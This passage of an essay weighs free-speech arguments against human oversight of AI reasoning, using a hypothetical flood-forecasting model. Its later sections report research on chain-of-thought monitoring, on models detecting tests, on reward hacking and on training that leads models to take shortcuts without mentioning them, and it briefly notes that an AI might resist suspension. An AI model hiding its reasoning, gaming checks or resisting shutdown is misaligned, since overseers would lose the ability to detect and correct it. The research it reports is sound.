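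But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, and calls it "pervasive and destructive". Officials who apply the order therefore start with an official view about which ideas distort the truth. Suppose the flood model's output includes the factual claim that the city's poorest districts have its oldest drains and will flood first. A cautious developer might worry that a federal buyer would see this as ideological. The easiest way to keep the contract would be to train the model not to consider income at all. The order doesn't require this, but the pressure resembles that on the bookseller in *Smith*, who might drop a lawful book to avoid a dispute about it.

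The order's main defence is that it governs only what the government buys. The order also advises the government to be cautious about regulating how models work in the private market. Barthold opposes most regulation of AI output but thinks that this order "just might be constitutional", because a government may control its own speech. He would object strongly if it applied to all models. The defence is reasonable as long as citizens can easily use models that the order hasn't affected. It weakens if developers find it cheaper to train one model for everybody, since the government's conditions would then shape the answers that private users receive.

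Agencies were still putting the policy into practice in autumn 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, had drafted a contract clause for AI. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles". According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the agency then made some of the changes that industry groups wanted and set its new rules to take effect on 19 October. On 23 October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had sent its purchasing officials guidance supporting the two principles.

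### Political censorship in Chinese models

China's government has gone much further. Sunstein describes draft rules from April 2023 that would have required AI companies to reflect "socialist core values" and barred them from offering certain accounts of history or making negative statements about the country's leaders. Rules like these apply to every supplier, so users can't avoid them by switching to another domestic company.

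The rules that Sunstein lists mostly concern a model's output, but censorship can also begin in training. According to Barthold, developers train Chinese models on data that the Communist Party has vetted and that includes a lot of state media. If a fact rarely appears in the training data, it is unlikely to have much influence on the model's answers, even if the rules allow the model to state it. Barthold compares a government-controlled model to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where old books disappear and new editions arrive with different footnotes. A government could rewrite the model much faster than the library, with fewer people noticing.

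There is some evidence of the effect on answers. Barthold cites a July 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which Chinese models had a fail rate of 60% on pro-China claims. A model can fail such a test either by repeating a false claim or by declining to discuss it, and these failures affect users differently. A student who asks about a massacre and gets a refusal learns that somebody doesn't want her to know about it, but if she gets the official story, with plausible reasons, she may never look any further. The audit supports the claim that users of these models receive distorted information. But its fail rate doesn't distinguish between the effects of training data, penalties on certain reasoning and filters on answers, so it doesn't show how much of the distortion comes from control over reasoning.

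The Chinese rules are close to the worst case under the argument from truth, because they cover a whole society, have no obvious end date, and forbid the criticism that might show they were a mistake. Meiklejohn's argument is harder to apply to them, because he thought that only people who govern themselves could claim this kind of freedom. His argument would condemn such rules in a democracy, but Dworkin's appeal to self-respect better explains what is wrong with them where citizens have no real vote.

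### How much of the reasoning the audience needs

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because users don't lose much when one model leaves out a consideration that others include. Readers can get the two sides of a question from different newspapers. Suppose a council consults three flood models, and each has a 30% chance of leaving out the new rainfall figures. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three leave out the figures is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If a regulation makes every developer train its model to leave them out, the chance is 100%. Real models often learn from similar data, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the chance without the regulation would be higher than 2.7%. But users still have a much stronger complaint against a rule for all developers than against one developer's choice, unless that developer supplies nearly everyone.

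All training influences what models consider, so the argument also needs a way to separate ordinary training from censorship. Sunstein's distinctions between laws help, although he applies them to output. Training a model never to conclude that a public work is unsafe discriminates by viewpoint. Training it not to think about public works at all discriminates by subject, and residents lose any analysis of the barrier, favourable or not. Requiring a model to write its reasoning in language an engineer can follow doesn't favour any conclusion. Training a model not to plan extortion does target content, but Sunstein points out that extortion has no First Amendment protection whether it comes from a person or from AI, so users lose nothing they had a right to receive.

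Correcting a mistake can be hard to tell apart from suppressing a viewpoint, since both change the model's conclusions. If the flood model confuses feet with metres, its developer should train it to stop. One useful test is whether the developer would have made the same correction if the mistake had made the barrier look safer. The developer in the original case fails this test because it acted on complaints, not on evidence that the analysis was wrong. The residents have a good moral complaint against it, but probably not a constitutional one, since the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies.

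*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) raises a more basic objection to arguments based on listeners' rights. It calls the listener's right perhaps the most compelling reason to protect AI output, but denies that having a listener turns output into speech. The crash of a falling tree isn't speech, even if somebody hears it. This objection has some force in a dispute about the word "speech" in the First Amendment, but less against an argument based on consequences, because people can need information that nobody has spoken. For example, a government that hid tide gauge readings before a storm would put lives at risk, even though the readings aren't speech.

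The tide gauge also shows that this kind of argument protects little. People who live by the sea want accurate readings, so they also want technicians to open the gauge, test it and recalibrate it when it drifts. They object only if somebody adjusts it to give false readings. If the case for protecting a model's reasoning rests on its audience's interests, it likewise gives the audience no reason to object to inspection or honest repair.

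### Which interference the case rules out

The case against restricting output is the strongest, at least when a government blocks answers because of their viewpoint. Massaro and Norton, Volokh and colleagues, Sunstein, and Bassini all give reasons against such restrictions, and those reasons apply without any further step.

The case against penalising AI reasoning depends on extending the arguments from truth and self-government to AI. If a government makes developers penalise a line of thought because it leads to unwelcome conclusions, users lose the answers that depended on it and may not find out. The argument therefore rules out such a penalty about as firmly as it rules out a ban on the answers. It gives a weaker reason against the same penalty when one developer among many imposes it, and no reason against training that removes real errors.

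Reading a model's reasoning deprives its users of nothing and often helps them. Volokh and colleagues suggest that disclosure rules may fit well with a protection that exists for listeners' benefit. A reader who benefits from knowing that a machine wrote an analysis should benefit even more from knowing which rainfall figures the machine used.

Reading a model's reasoning can still do indirect harm. McCarthy-Jones discusses a European requirement that developers publish summaries of the copyrighted material they train on, which he compares to making AI share its library record. The summaries could help people judge a model's biases, but they could also pressure companies to avoid legal but controversial books. Officials who read a model's reasoning could create similar pressure if developers expected trouble whenever those officials found an unpopular idea.

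The other risk is to users' privacy. When someone thinks a problem through with a model, its chain of thought may repeat what she has told it about her religion, politics or marriage. An official who reads it is then reading her thoughts, which human rights law forbids states to make people reveal. The reply cards in *Lamont* raised a milder version of the same problem. Privacy is therefore a reason to limit who may read the reasoning and to remove users' names and personal details first. For example, an inspector can check how the flood model weighs rainfall without learning which resident asked whether to sell her house.

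## The case that truth and self-government favour human oversight of AI deliberation

People who rely on a model's analysis want somebody to check and correct it. Oversight means people's ability to inspect, correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Its advocates argue that truth and self-government also give the public positive reasons to examine AI reasoning and intervene when it goes wrong. They think legal protection for what models write would make this harder.

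### Why a legal shield would obstruct safety law

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a legislature can't just require safe models, because nobody can read the weights that training produces well enough to certify that they are safe. The law has to let a model produce text, test the text for danger, and attach consequences to the results, such as a ban on releasing the model. It also needs a margin for error, because users keep finding prompts that get round safeguards. A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison may, with the right prompt, explain how to make a nerve agent, so Salib wants the law to act on the less dangerous answers too.

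If a model's output were protected speech, such a law would restrict speech because of its content. American courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. A ban on recipes for nerve agents might survive, but the margin for error might not, because it covers text that is much less dangerous. The test for speech that may cause violence, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), suits such a law even less. It allows punishment only when a speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A court may find no intention in a model, and a safety law is meant to work long before harm is imminent.

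Salib argues that a language model's output is nobody's protected speech. A developer builds the model to write almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject, so the output doesn't communicate the developer's views. It isn't the user's speech either. If someone asks a friend for a haiku about pasta and the friend gets the recipe wrong, the mistake is the friend's. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it has none over text that no person expressed. Salib accepts that the model itself might contribute to truth and democracy, but points out that people in Belgium do too, and the Supreme Court holds that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights.

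The comparison with Belgians is a good point about American law, but it is weaker as an argument about who should have free speech. Salib admits that excluding outsiders hinders the search for truth, since true ideas can come from anywhere. His reason for limiting who has the freedom is that people also use speech to defraud, threaten and conspire, so a legal system that grants free speech must be able to impose duties on whoever has it.

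Salib would give AI output some protection because Americans may want to read it. He thinks courts should treat this interest as they treated the interest of the professors who wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, the Belgian Marxist. A legitimate and genuine government reason would then be enough to justify a restriction. Sunstein thinks *Mandel* depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib replies with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. California let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, and the Court accepted the state's explanation that press attention had given some prisoners a troublesome influence over others. Salib reads *Lamont*, the case about foreign propaganda in the mail, as mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, though Justice Brennan's separate opinion relied directly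 on the right to receive publications.

Under Salib's deferential test, courts would uphold sensible safety laws, but they might also uphold bad ones. A government that wanted the flood warning removed could say it was preventing panic. Salib expects laws against false or bigoted output to face more difficulty than laws against deadly output, and he requires that the government's reason not be a pretext. Residents would need judges to enforce that requirement more firmly than the Court did in *Mandel*.

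His article is about output, but legal protection for output would probably cover the chain of thought too, since a model generates both as text. A law requiring developers to train models not to plan sabotage could then face the same strict tests as a law about the models' final answers.

### A test of human contribution

Kate Crawford, who studies technology and society at the University of Southern California, has proposed a way to decide which AI output counts as somebody's speech. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she borrows a test from the U.S. Copyright Office based on how much creative work a human contributed and how far that person could have predicted the result. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article passes the test. An artist who chooses among hundreds of unpredictable images can claim her selection and arrangement, but not the images themselves.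 A campaign worker fails the test if she gives a swarm of AI agents a general goal and lets them write and post thousands of messages.

Crawford worries that people who can't afford lawyers might stop using AI to help them write. She suggests that drafts or chat logs showing real human work should create a presumption of protection. Output produced faster than anybody could oversee would be presumed unprotected. At least one court has reasoned similarly. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

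The test classifies speakers well but is a poor guide to what an audience needs. The flood model's warning would fail both parts, because no human composed it or could have predicted it. Crawford answers that AI output recombines past human expression, which people can generally get in other ways. But even if the survey and the rainfall figures are public, the model may be the only source that has combined them for this barrier, so the residents' interest in the warning needs separate consideration. The test is still useful to advocates of oversight because, under it, a developer couldn't refuse an inspection by claiming that the model's reasoning was the company's own expression.

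### Reasoning that others can refute

Mill's account of when we may trust a belief also supports inspecting an AI's reasoning. He writes in *On Liberty* that our best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Suppose the flood model reports to the council that the barrier is safe, but nobody may see its reasoning. An engineer who disagrees can't show where the model went wrong, and the residents can test the conclusion only by waiting for a flood. If the engineer could read the reasoning, she might notice that the model used rainfall figures from 1990.

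Suppose 10 in every 100 such verdicts rest on a serious mistake, and an engineer who reads the reasoning catches 7 of the 10 without rejecting any sound verdict. Of the 93 verdicts left, 3 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%. The council has better grounds for believing these verdicts because somebody tried to refute them and failed. The improvement depends on mistakes showing up in the written reasoning, and we can learn how often they do only through experiments.

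One objection is that this argument would also justify reading people's minds, since people make mistakes in private too. But Mill thought that fear keeps timid people from following their own ideas. Forced disclosure would worsen that fear, and a model that feels nothing doesn't have it. People also have other ways to expose their beliefs to criticism. A hydrologist can defend her conclusion to a colleague or answer questions in court, and her clients can compare her past predictions with what happened. A model can answer questions too, but its later explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

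Refutation also has to lead to correction, because Mill trusted people's judgment on the grounds that they can correct their mistakes. If the engineer points out that the rainfall figures are old, the model may revise its answer in that conversation, but other copies will go on using them until the developer changes the data or the weights. Mill's premise therefore supports changing a model when evidence shows that it is wrong, but not penalising an argument merely because it is unwelcome, since nobody can refute an argument that the model never writes down.

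### When an opinion becomes an act

Mill thought the law could punish a speaker who stirs up a mob outside a corn dealer's house, but not a newspaper that prints the same opinion. Newspaper readers have time to think and to hear a reply, but a mob may attack before anyone can answer the speaker. Justice Brandeis likewise wrote in *Whitney* that people should answer falsehood with more speech if there is time for discussion to expose it.

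An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can leave almost no time between reasoning and acting. Suppose the city connects the flood model to its sluice gates. During a storm, the model concludes that opening gate 4 would relieve the barrier but flood Canal Street, and decides to open it. A human official with the same plan would have to telephone the gatekeeper, who might object. The model can send the command within a second of deciding. In this respect, its plan is more like the speech to the mob than the newspaper article.

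Not everything in the model's reasoning is an incitement. If the model considers opening gate 4, predicts that Canal Street would flood and rejects the idea, it has reasoned as the residents would want. It couldn't compare the options without considering the bad ones. Mill's limit therefore applies to a plan that the system has adopted and can carry out, not to every dangerous possibility it mentions.

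In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that the authorities may step in if they see somebody evidently preparing to commit a crime. But he warns that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some offence easier. He balances these concerns in his treatment of poisons, opposing a general ban because people also buy them for innocent purposes, but letting the law require warning labels and a register of who bought what and why. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a log of its reasoning and a power to hold dangerous commands until a person approves them.

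Reading the log could make the second measure much less burdensome. Suppose the agent sends 200 gate commands in a season, two of which would cause disasters that do 500 units of harm each, and holding a command for approval does 3 units of harm through delay. If the city holds all 200 and the reviewer stops one disaster, the delays do 600 units of harm to prevent 500. Now suppose a program scans the agent's reasoning and holds only the 20 commands for which the agent mentions flooding an inhabited street. The delays then do 60 units of harm, so if the reviewer still stops one disaster, the city is 440 units better off. This works only if the agent mentions the flooding in its reasoning about the dangerous commands.

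Salib would have the law step in even earlier, before a developer releases the model. The corn-dealer example gives this less support, because at that stage no crowd has gathered outside the dealer's house. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument. A town can recover from one badly opened gate, but if a model helps someone start a pandemic, it may be too late to discuss the mistake.

### Citizens who can't see how decisions are made

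Meiklejohn's argument gives a different reason for oversight. He held that anyone who screens out views on the residents' behalf takes over a judgment that belongs to them. He was thinking of officials, but software can do the same. Suppose the city asks a model to summarise 3,000 comments on the barrier, and the model leaves out 400 about drains as irrelevant. The council votes without having seen those comments, and the residents don't know that any were left out. They can object only if they can find out how the model sorted the comments.

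A council must justify its decisions to voters, so it would be odd to protect an AI model's reasoning from those voters when the model prepares the council's decisions. Meiklejohn defended legislators' complete immunity for what they say in debate, and someone might ask for similar freedom for an AI system that does part of their work. But legislators are the voters' agents, and the model is an assistant to those agents. Legislators also normally debate in public, and voters can remove them.

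Oversight can also help people see where an argument came from. Crawford imagines someone telling an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system then writes thousands of messages, tests which ones spread and chooses whom to target. Each message might look like an ordinary voter's opinion. A moderator who knew they all came from one source could treat them as one contribution, but she might need the system's records to find out. Salib notes the legal difficulty that American courts don't let the government limit some people's speech to give everyone an equal share. He asks whether that rule can last once AI systems can copy themselves almost for free and crowd out human speech.

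### Rights and the off-switch

According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to stop a dangerous one. An off-switch is the last resort of oversight when inspection and correction have failed. If a court had to hear an AI system's objections before anyone could switch it off, the system might do great damage in the meantime.

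Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply in their paper that the law already has ways to handle such conflicts. They consider a future AI system that the law recognises as a person in its own right, with a right to continue existing. They don't think current language models qualify, and they don't advocate building systems that would. Their argument depends on the difference between deleting a system and pausing it. If its operators save the weights and the current state, they can later restart it where it stopped. A pause therefore limits its liberty without ending its existence, and governments already limit human liberty through quarantine and the detention of dangerous people.

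Courts that balance rights ask whether a restriction is proportionate, including whether a milder measure would work. Deleting an AI person because of what it might do would be hard to justify if a pause, a much easier step to justify, would protect people equally well. Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted monitoring system could suspend a dangerous AI person immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with a representative speaking for the suspended system. The government would have to keep justifying the suspension at regular intervals, since a pause that never ended would amount to deletion.

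This answers much of the critics' worry, because the hearing comes after the suspension. But a review board could still wrongly restart a system, a risk the paper acknowledges. A capable system might also resist suspension, which legal permission alone cannot prevent. Alexander and Simon suggest that a credible promise to restart the system would make resistance less attractive. That is plausible for a system that cares about its future, but nobody has tested it on AI persons, because none exists.

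The flood model is a simpler case. If a legislature gives it a derivative right for the residents' sake, its position is much like that of a business corporation. Alexander and Simon point out that corporations raise no special off-switch problem, because the state creates them and can dissolve them. The town would only have to weigh what people would gain or lose by stopping the model. Stopping it during a storm might deprive them of a useful forecast, but leaving it on would be worse if it had started opening the wrong gates.

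An absolute protection would rule out that comparison. Human rights law doesn't let a state read a person's thoughts, even when that would help others. If an AI person had the same protection for its forum internum, nobody could inspect its reasoning to check whether it was planning an attack. The off-switch argument can't solve this, because it concerns liberty of action, which the law already limits. Alexander and Simon say that AI persons might have a right to privacy that conflicts with continuous monitoring, and leave the question for future work.

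The conflict would be serious for a system with experiences. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. The company that created her monitors her, deceives her in tests, erases her memories and alters her mind until she stops having thoughts it dislikes. They conclude that the presumption against creating such systems is strong, though they don't recommend leaving them unaligned. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts in early 2025 how the welfare of conscious computer systems would interact with AI safety, and found little agreement. Respondents mentioned that monitoring and shutdown could harm such systems, but also that tools for understanding a model's internal states could help with both welfare and safety.

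A protection that exists only for people's sake, like the flood model's, avoids this conflict. It is easy to weigh against safety, but the developer can also easily override it. If the developer decides what benefits the public, it can convince itself that councils are better off without alarming analyses.

### Who does the overseeing

The strongest reply to the case for human oversight is that the public mostly doesn't do the overseeing. Employees of the company that built an advanced model are best placed to inspect and retrain it. Salib wrote in 2024 that efforts to make AI safe were voluntary measures by just a few companies, and probably too small from society's point of view. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed widely expected companies to lead the development of any conscious systems. Human oversight of AI reasoning, whether required by law or defended by philosophers, may therefore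 mean in practice that a few firms decide which considerations reach millions of users.

Better oversight techniques could make this worse, because successful control serves whatever aims the controller has. A method that reliably removes dangerous plans from a model's reasoning could probably also remove criticism of the company. In Bradley and Saad's fictional story, the company that perfects control over Emma goes on to prepare special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

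American law may also make it hard for the public to oversee the developers who supervise AI. Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information towards protecting editorial autonomy. Once judges regard a platform's content moderation as editorial judgment, laws that require or forbid particular practices are presumptively unconstitutional. Mei thinks this threatens to detach the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. If courts also treated a developer's shaping of its model's reasoning as editorial judgment, the company could censor that reasoning and claim the same constitutional protection as a newspaper. Salib and Crawford would deny it that protection, at least for text that no human expressed. But the residents would then have less protection against a government that wanted to shape the reasoning itself.

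This reply shows that private oversight doesn't satisfy the premises we took from Mill and Meiklejohn. Mill's invitation to find mistakes goes to the whole world, so a company that lets only its own staff look for them hasn't really issued it. Meiklejohn's moderator may keep order because the meeting can overrule her, but users can't overrule a developer. The reply doesn't show that nobody should oversee AI reasoning. If the town abandoned oversight, the developer would still have influence through its choice of training data and scoring, and fewer people could detect it.

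Public accountability would therefore have to start by giving access to people the developer doesn't pay or choose. The council's engineer should be able to read the reasoning behind the verdict on the barrier, and a public inspector should be able to compare it with the reasoning the model gave other towns. The developer would also need to record any training meant to change how the model reasons about floods, why it did the training, and how the model performed before and after. Otherwise, an inspector might examine the retrained model and never learn that an earlier version had predicted a collapse.

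Keeping old versions would make those records much more useful. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the AI company Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic cited the models' possible welfare, but stored weights would also let a public inspector, not only the developer, compare old and new versions.

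Residents would also need a way to act on what the inspector found. Alexander and Simon propose published rules, an impartial decision-maker, written reasons and a right of appeal for AI persons, and these procedures would suit residents well. Under their scheme, people could also challenge the whole system in court and change it by democratic vote. For the flood model, the council could receive notice before a major change to the model's reasoning and ask an independent panel to delay it. In an emergency, the developer could pause the model first and explain afterwards.

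Elected legislators, not the developer, should decide which dangers justify intervention, but the inspector they appoint would need limits too. She could order the developer to correct a faulty calculation or stop an agent from opening gates without approval, but not to make the model more favourable to the government. Courts would have to enforce that limit, because an official whose flood report embarrassed the mayor might be under pressure to change the report rather than have the barrier fixed.

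Some AI reasoning can't safely be made public. If a model works out how to make a nerve agent, publishing its reasoning would help attackers as well as people scrutinising the model. A small group of inspectors would have to examine it in private, and the public would have to trust them instead of the developer. The inspectors could still publish how many serious problems they found, how often developers fixed them, and how often officials overruled the inspectors. Voters could use those figures to judge the system without seeing the dangerous details.

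## What happens to AI reasoning when it is read or penalised

An engineer inspects the flood model's reasoning to learn which considerations produced its verdict. If her inspection changes what the model writes, she may learn less than she thinks, and if it changes what the model takes into account, the residents may get worse advice. People who want to shield AI deliberation and people who want to oversee it therefore disagree partly about the factual question of whether interference makes it less truthful.

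A model's deliberation becomes less truthful if it reaches false conclusions more often, or if its written reasoning describes less accurately how it reached its conclusions. A model that correctly predicts the barrier's collapse but leaves its real reasons out of the text has only the second fault, which is the one most AI experiments examine. The nearest evidence about people concerns what they are willing to look up when someone may be watching.

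### How people behave under surveillance

Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they fear official attention. The effect is hard to measure, since researchers must count things that people didn't do. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes decades of doubt about it. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's data-gathering because the complainants' feeling of being chilled wasn't a specific harm. Even Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the effect, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

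In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed PRISM, an online surveillance programme run by the US government. The programme was already operating, so a sudden change in behaviour that month would probably be caused by people learning about it.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches before and after the disclosures, using 282 search terms in eleven countries. According to the website Priceonomics, the terms included some that a Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media, and 50 relatively neutral ones. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. If searches for sensitive terms fell and searches for neutral ones didn't, a general decline in Google use couldn't explain the drop.

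The effect of surveillance on searches was real but small. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) puts the fall in searches for sensitive terms at 5%. Some people had shared the study online as proof that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, a claim that StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration. Americans' searches overall kept increasing, while searches for words that might interest the government decreased slightly. Priceonomics adds that users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as those for escorts, but Americans didn't.

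Penney used Wikipedia's published traffic figures to study 48 articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, including dirty bombs and suicide attacks. To check that people find these subjects sensitive, Penney had 415 online workers rate them, for instance by saying whether they would be likely to delete their browser history after reading about them.

The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. At June 2013, the second line was over 30% below the first, and the long-term trend changed too. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* quotes a smaller figure from the study, a 19.5% fall in average monthly views, which compares the whole period before the disclosures with the whole period after.

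The Signpost points out that the study counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain part of the fall in the averages, though a gradual move doesn't explain a sudden break well. Penney also ran the analysis on Wikipedia's total traffic to rule out a general decline. Wars also send readers to articles about terrorism for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Traffic figures don't record motives, so fear is an inference from the timing of the fall and the subjects of the articles. The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates from different sites and measures as far apart as 5% and 30%.

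Still, some of these people stopped looking things up, even though it was legal and most of them had no reason to expect punishment. So people's thinking can narrow merely because others may be reading what they look up, much as Mill feared that public disapproval narrowed the thinking of timid people.

### What could take the place of fear in a model

Opening a stored log changes neither the text nor the model. If the model also has no feelings, it can't dread the inspection, so reading the log can affect its reasoning only if its input mentions the inspection or if what the reader finds influences later training.

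Telling an AI system about an inspection can change its output even if it has no feelings, because any text in a model's input can affect what it produces. The Decoder describes a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The study found signs that models detect when they are being tested. If a model behaved better in tests than elsewhere, the results would mislead inspectors about its behaviour outside tests.

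How much this matters for written reasoning depends on how much a model can deliberately shape that reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 reasoning models could barely reshape their reasoning on request, although they did slightly better when told about monitoring. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's models.

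In models, unlike in people, an inspector can measure the effect of monitoring directly. She can give two copies of a model the same hundred questions about flood defences, tell only one copy that an engineer will read its reasoning, and compare the results. Nobody could make this comparison with Wikipedia's readers, because they had all lived through the same news. The comparison is weaker if the model has learned about monitoring from its training data, because both copies would then already be reacting to it.

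Influence on later training is a more serious problem because it can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer reads the reasoning from ten training runs, discards the nine in which the model talks about cheating, and releases the tenth. The tenth model may be honest, or it may cheat without mentioning it. The developer has selected for reasoning that looks clean, even though no score depended on the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn of a similar pressure when developers repeatedly use what they read to fix flaws in their training tasks. They also note that people who see a model's reasoning while rating its answers may be influenced by it, and that later training can pass their preferences on to the model.

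### Why unpenalised reasoning is informative

In a joint position paper, Korbak and colleagues from competing AI companies, government and independent organisations argue that reasoning models give overseers an unusual opportunity to spot signs of bad intentions. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so the answers are a poor place to look for such signs. If training scores only the final answer, the reasoning before it is under much less pressure to look good, and may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares such reasoning to a private space where a person can think without being punished for "thought crimes".

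Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing and why. One reason Korbak and colleagues give for expecting it is that models need to write out some kinds of reasoning. In the usual design, a language model has a fixed number of layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom for further work only as written text. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, just as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The text is usually readable because models learn to write from human language, but nothing guarantees that it will stay readable.

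The second reason is propensity, as models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a task have written things like "Let's hack". Propensity is less dependable than necessity because training could remove it without making the model less capable. But necessity has limits too, since a simple harmful act may take little reasoning, and a model can write out an innocent part of its reasoning while the rest stays in its activations.

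OpenAI tested monitorability with 13 evaluations. In one kind, researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling people what they wanted to hear. This result matters for the flood model, because softening a warning to please a council is the same kind of fault.

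Asking the model questions afterwards also helped monitors. They learned more from the reasoning it wrote before replying than from the replies themselves, so an engineer who could only question the flood model would be worse off than one who could also read its reasoning.

These advantages may not last. OpenAI found in 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did little harm to monitorability. By November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models which are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which weakens the argument from necessity. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning are both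 imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. According to OpenAI's safety document for Astra, a later model, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

Developers can keep some of the benefit by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can come close to a larger one in ability while being easier to monitor. It uses more computing and is slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

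### How a penalty changes what a model writes

Penalising reasoning, unlike reading it, changes the model, but perhaps not in the way the developer wants. Suppose a developer trains the flood model on past storms and gives each forecast 10 points if it passes an automatic check. Careful calculation passes 60% of the time. Copying the forecast for an earlier storm passes 90% of the time, because the check is crude. The developer notices the copying and starts to subtract 4 points whenever the reasoning mentions it. The average scores are then as follows:

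| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates and never mentions copying | 6 | 6 |
| Considers copying, rejects it and calculates | 6 | 2 |
| Copies and says so | 9 | 5 |
| Copies without saying so | 9 | 9 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Copying was already a problem before the penalty, but a model that copied had nothing to gain by leaving it out of its reasoning. With the penalty, copying without mentioning it scores highest. The penalty also gave the lowest score to the model that considered the shortcut and rejected it, which is how the residents would want it to reason.

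The penalty would work better if the model couldn't copy without writing about it. Training can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so if the model never copied silently, the penalty would favour calculation. Whether the penalty backfires therefore depends on how much the task makes the model think in writing and how often the model already copies silently.

The developer could also fix the check. If copying passed only 30% of the time, it would earn 3 points against 6 for calculation, and the developer would not need to score the reasoning. The developer would probably have found the flaw by reading about it in that reasoning.

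### Google's evidence from a small training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, gives some direct evidence of what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model, and looked for shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training, mentions of such shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

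Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. If shortcuts themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, there would be 126 by the end. Of the first 100, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned in the reasoning. Of the 126, about 46 would be silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Discussion of shortcuts fell by much more, 61%, so the reasoning may also have included less about each shortcut, or less often discussed shortcuts that the model didn't take.

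Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. A model's vocabulary can drift during training for many reasons, so this comparison supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in such talk.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts. Shortcuts often become more common in ordinary training because they score well, and we can't tell from the steady amount of talk in the second run whether that happened there. The evidence also comes from a small run, and larger models or different tasks might respond differently. But it does show that a model can come to write much less about a fault without the fault becoming less common.

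### Accidental scoring in released models

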